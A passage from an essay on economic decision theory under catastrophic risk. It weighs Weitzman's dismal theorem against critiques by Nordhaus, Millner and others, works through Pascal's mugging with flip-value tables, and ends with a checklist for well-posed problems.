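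But the infinity comes from outcomes that make little sense. At y = −50, a person who now spends $20,000 a year would have less than a trillionth of a cent to spend. She would have died long before her spending fell that low, yet the utility function assigns each further fall a much larger loss than the last.

### Where the loss stops

Weitzman knew this, and he set a lower bound on consumption. He tied the bound to λ, which measures how much extra consumption people would demand for accepting a small risk of the worst outcome. For the death of one person, he took λ to be roughly 100 times yearly consumption. When η is 2, the bound is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption.

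Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that consumption falls all the way to the floor. Marginal utility today is 1.

| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | λ | Added to expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | 100 |

If the fall stops at 1%, we can ignore the catastrophe when we decide how much to save for the future. If it stops at 0.01%, the catastrophe matters a hundred times as much as everything else combined. The catastrophe and everything else matter equally when the floor is 0.1%, with λ at about 1,000. Weitzman thinks that λ should be much higher than 100 when civilisation or life on Earth is at stake, and he offers 1,000 as an example. So adding a floor gives a defined verdict, but the verdict depends on where the floor is, and nobody knows how to rule out the value at which it changes.

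### When nearly identical distributions disagree

The economist John Geweke had already found the mathematical problem in a different setting. In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), he called the existence of expected utility "fragile" for utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. Nordhaus summarises two of Geweke's examples. Expected utility is finite for every η if the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with a known mean and variance, but it is infinite in size for every η except 1 if people have to learn the mean and variance from data.

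A normal distribution gives a probability of 0.270% to results more than three standard deviations from the mean, and a t-distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom gives 0.277%. No realistic set of data could distinguish the two, yet expected utility is finite under the normal distribution and minus infinity under the t-distribution. An analyst who reports a finite answer from the normal distribution should therefore repeat the calculation with a slightly fatter tail.

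### Whether any policy helps

The economists John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp pointed out that an infinite expected marginal utility concerns only the first tiny sacrifice, so it doesn't determine how much we should spend. Suppose consumption will stay at today's level except for the one-in-a-million chance of a fall to 0.01% of that level, and we can store some consumption that will certainly survive. Without discounting, storing the first sliver is worth about a hundred times as much as consuming it now. But we should store only about 0.6% of a year's consumption. People would then have sixty times as much if the catastrophe came, and storing a further sliver would be worth no more than consuming it now.

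Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts this argument but doubts that it applies to the climate, where no policy can deliver anything to the future with certainty. He supposes instead that spending on emission cuts changes the probabilities of extreme warming. Let consumption shrink with the power γ of the temperature rise, and let the probability density of the temperature rise shrink with the power g. The effect of a policy on expected utility is then finite only if

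g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

For a doubling of carbon dioxide, Millner uses a theoretical distribution in which g is 2. For the verdict to be defined, η then has to be below 1.5 if γ is 2, the value in Nordhaus's climate model, or below 1.15 if γ is 6.7, Weitzman's later estimate. Economists often use an η of 2, which puts the verdict in the undefined class on either damage estimate.

Nordhaus replies that possible warming has an upper limit. He takes data from an Antarctic ice core to suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. With that limit, the expected loss is finite as long as some consumption is left at 12°C. He also notes that an infinite loss need not affect a choice. If no policy can stop the very worst asteroids, the loss from them is the same under every policy, so we can ignore it when comparing policies. An analyst should therefore test the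 difference between two options as well as each option's total.

Nordhaus's other evidence comes from economic history. If the probability density of very low consumption shrinks in proportion to consumption raised to the power k, expected marginal utility is infinite only when η is at least 1 + k. Nordhaus collected ten-year falls in output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and his estimates of the exponent for the worst falls range from about 2.3 to 4.5. Taking k as 3, he concludes that η would have to be at least 4, higher than the values economists normally observe.

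This flip value is closer to the usual η of 2 than it looks. Nordhaus describes his estimates as slopes of the cumulative distribution, whose exponent is one higher than that of the density in his formula. An estimate of 3 therefore puts the flip at 3 rather than 4. For the most severe disasters he estimates 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, so the flip is well within one standard error of 2. A collapsing country can also get food and loans from its neighbours, which a planet can't do.

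### Changing the shape of the utility function

Nordhaus also objects to the utility function. Suppose we could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. With η above 1 and no floor, we ought to pay even if the chance of a collision that reduced consumption to zero were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which nobody would do. With a floor, the probability has an ordinary flip value, above which we should pay. If $10 trillion is a tenth of the world's yearly consumption and η is 2, that value is about 1 in 900 with the floor at 1%, or 1 in 90,000 with the floor at 0.01%.

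Millner finds this the most robust criticism of the theorem. He replaces constant relative risk aversion with a broader family, harmonic absolute risk aversion, and reports that welfare then stays finite even with fat tails. A simple member of this family adds a small constant b to consumption. With η at 2, marginal utility is then proportional to 1/(C + b)², which stays finite as C falls to zero. If b is 1% of today's consumption, the one-in-a-million chance that consumption falls to 0.01% of today's level adds 0.01 to expected marginal utility instead of 100.

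At today's consumption, this function has a relative risk aversion of 1.98 instead of 2, so it would be hard to tell from the original by looking at ordinary choices. Different values of b would also be hard to tell apart this way, yet the same catastrophe adds 0.83 when b is 0.1% and 25 when b is 0.01%. Millner is confident that individuals would not pay large sums to avoid very improbable catastrophes, but he warns that this may not settle what a society should pay. He shows that social welfare can lack a lower limit even when every member's utility has one, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the total.

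Weitzman had answered a similar, earlier critique by Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function, cutting off the distribution or adding a floor. The result is a large finite number whose size depends on how we remove it. He adds that Nordhaus's own models all use constant relative risk aversion. If that utility function is unfit for extreme outcomes, the conclusions of those models are in doubt too.

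Weitzman seems to me the more persuasive on this point, though it supports less than the theorem's name suggests.

Weitzman calls for sensitivity analyses that try many functional forms for extreme outcomes, and he would accept any conclusion that held across them. The functional form can matter more than any single parameter. Nordhaus's model treats damage from warming as a percentage of output. Weitzman reports that if the damage is subtracted from utility as a separate loss, the model's optimal emission cuts are much stricter, even without uncertainty.

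*High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) describes a test of this kind, which put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into a climate model. The welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but under some plausible assumptions the rate at which people discount the future still affected them.

### Ordinary one-in-a-million risks

A small probability doesn't by itself make a verdict depend on the specification. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off, and hardly anyone considers this a case of Pascal's mugging.

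Suppose a five-minute check would remove a one-in-a-million risk of death for someone who expects 15,000 more happy days. With linear utility, the check is worth 0.015 of a day, or 21.6 minutes. With the limited-growth function, it is worth 21.6 minutes if B is 10¹⁶ days, 21.8 minutes if B is 10⁶ days, and 28 minutes if B is only 30,000 days, because the more sharply curved function makes her more cautious about death. She should make the check under all of these functions, even though the values they give Bostrom's promise differ by a factor of a trillion or more.

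The verdict also holds if the probability is somewhat lower. With linear utility, it reverses when the risk falls to about 1 in 4.3 million, and records of millions of flights can establish whether a risk is that low. Ignoring all probabilities below a cutoff as high as Buffon's would also reverse the verdict, but risks like this one are a reason to reject such a cutoff.

The verdict can be stable even when a catastrophe would affect the whole planet. Estimates of the chance that a planet-killing asteroid hits Earth in a given century are around 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 8 to 80 deaths a year. If a programme costing $10 million a year could prevent every such collision, it would cost at most $1.25 million per life saved, which is less than rich governments commonly pay to prevent a death. The programme is therefore worthwhile even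 if we leave out all future generations.

### A pint to save humanity

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on those future generations. He hands a descendant of Pascal published estimates that Earth could remain habitable for a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, about 10¹⁶ people could still live. He then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is developing the only vaccine, and it needs another £2 for its electricity bill.

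Pascal gives the plague a credence of 1 in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the story about the brewery 1 in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁵, so buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. The mugger accepts this and divides by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days at 20,000 days to a life. The mugger mistakenly says 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint.

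To find the flip values, we need to know what else £2 could do. Suppose a charity could use it to add ten days to someone's life, and Pascal values everyone's days equally, as he says he does.

| Assumption | In the dialogue | Pascal should give to the charity if |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the whole story | 10⁻¹⁵ | It is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Possible future lives | 10¹⁶ | There are fewer than 5 × 10¹³ |
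| Chance that humanity lasts the billion years | 1% | It is below 0.005% |
| Whose lives count | Everyone who might live | Only people alive today count |

The published estimates support only the second row. Pascal made up the credences, and he could hardly say why the brewery's story should get 1 in a million rather than 1 in 200 million, a difference large enough to change the verdict.

The 99% also rests on an unstated assumption about when extinction would come. Dividing by a hundred ignores everyone who would live before it happened. If humanity instead faced the same risk of extinction in every century, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would mean it lasted about 1,000 centuries on average, with a billion lives in each, and the pint would be worth 20 days. At 1 in 100, the pint would be worth two days. The verdict changes at a risk of 1 in 500 per century, and informed people could defend figures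 on either side of that. So Pascal's choice depends on which risk he assumes, even if every fact the mugger cites about the Earth is correct.

The mugger then tells Pascal that his whole life will be like this. For example, the route to one of two grocery shops passes a diplomatic building, where Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal counters that the shop on that route has calming blue packaging while the other has an aggressive orange, so some future leader who shops at the blue one might make a less rash decision. The mugger replies that two absurd stories needn't be equally probable.

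He is right, but this doesn't tell Pascal where to shop. With 10¹⁶ possible lives and a 1% chance that humanity lasts, ten minutes of Pascal's time is worth a change of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ in the probability of the plague or war. Pascal can't estimate the difference in risk between the shops that finely, and he doesn't know which shop is safer. Reporting the flip value is more honest than reporting an expected utility when the flip value is this far below anything he could measure.

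### A checklist

| A well-posed problem states | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|
| What the large number counts, and from which baseline | Days or lives turn into "utility" partway through the argument |
| Whose utility function applies, and over what range anyone has measured it | Choices about ordinary amounts are the only support for an astronomical value |
| Whether utility has a limit, and roughly where | The answer is "utility is bounded", with no figure |
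| How it handles values that are indeterminate or disputed | One precise function appears without a reason |
| The scale, if it combines several functions | Nobody says which payoff counts the same on all of them |
| A credence for the particular promise made | The same credence serves for a promise of any size |
| Remote outcomes of every option | The vast payoff appears on one side only |
| Whether the expected utilities converge | The total changes whenever the cutoff moves |
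| The decision rule, chosen before the verdict | A threshold lies just above the probability that caused trouble |
| The values at which the verdict flips | The analysis ends with a single number |
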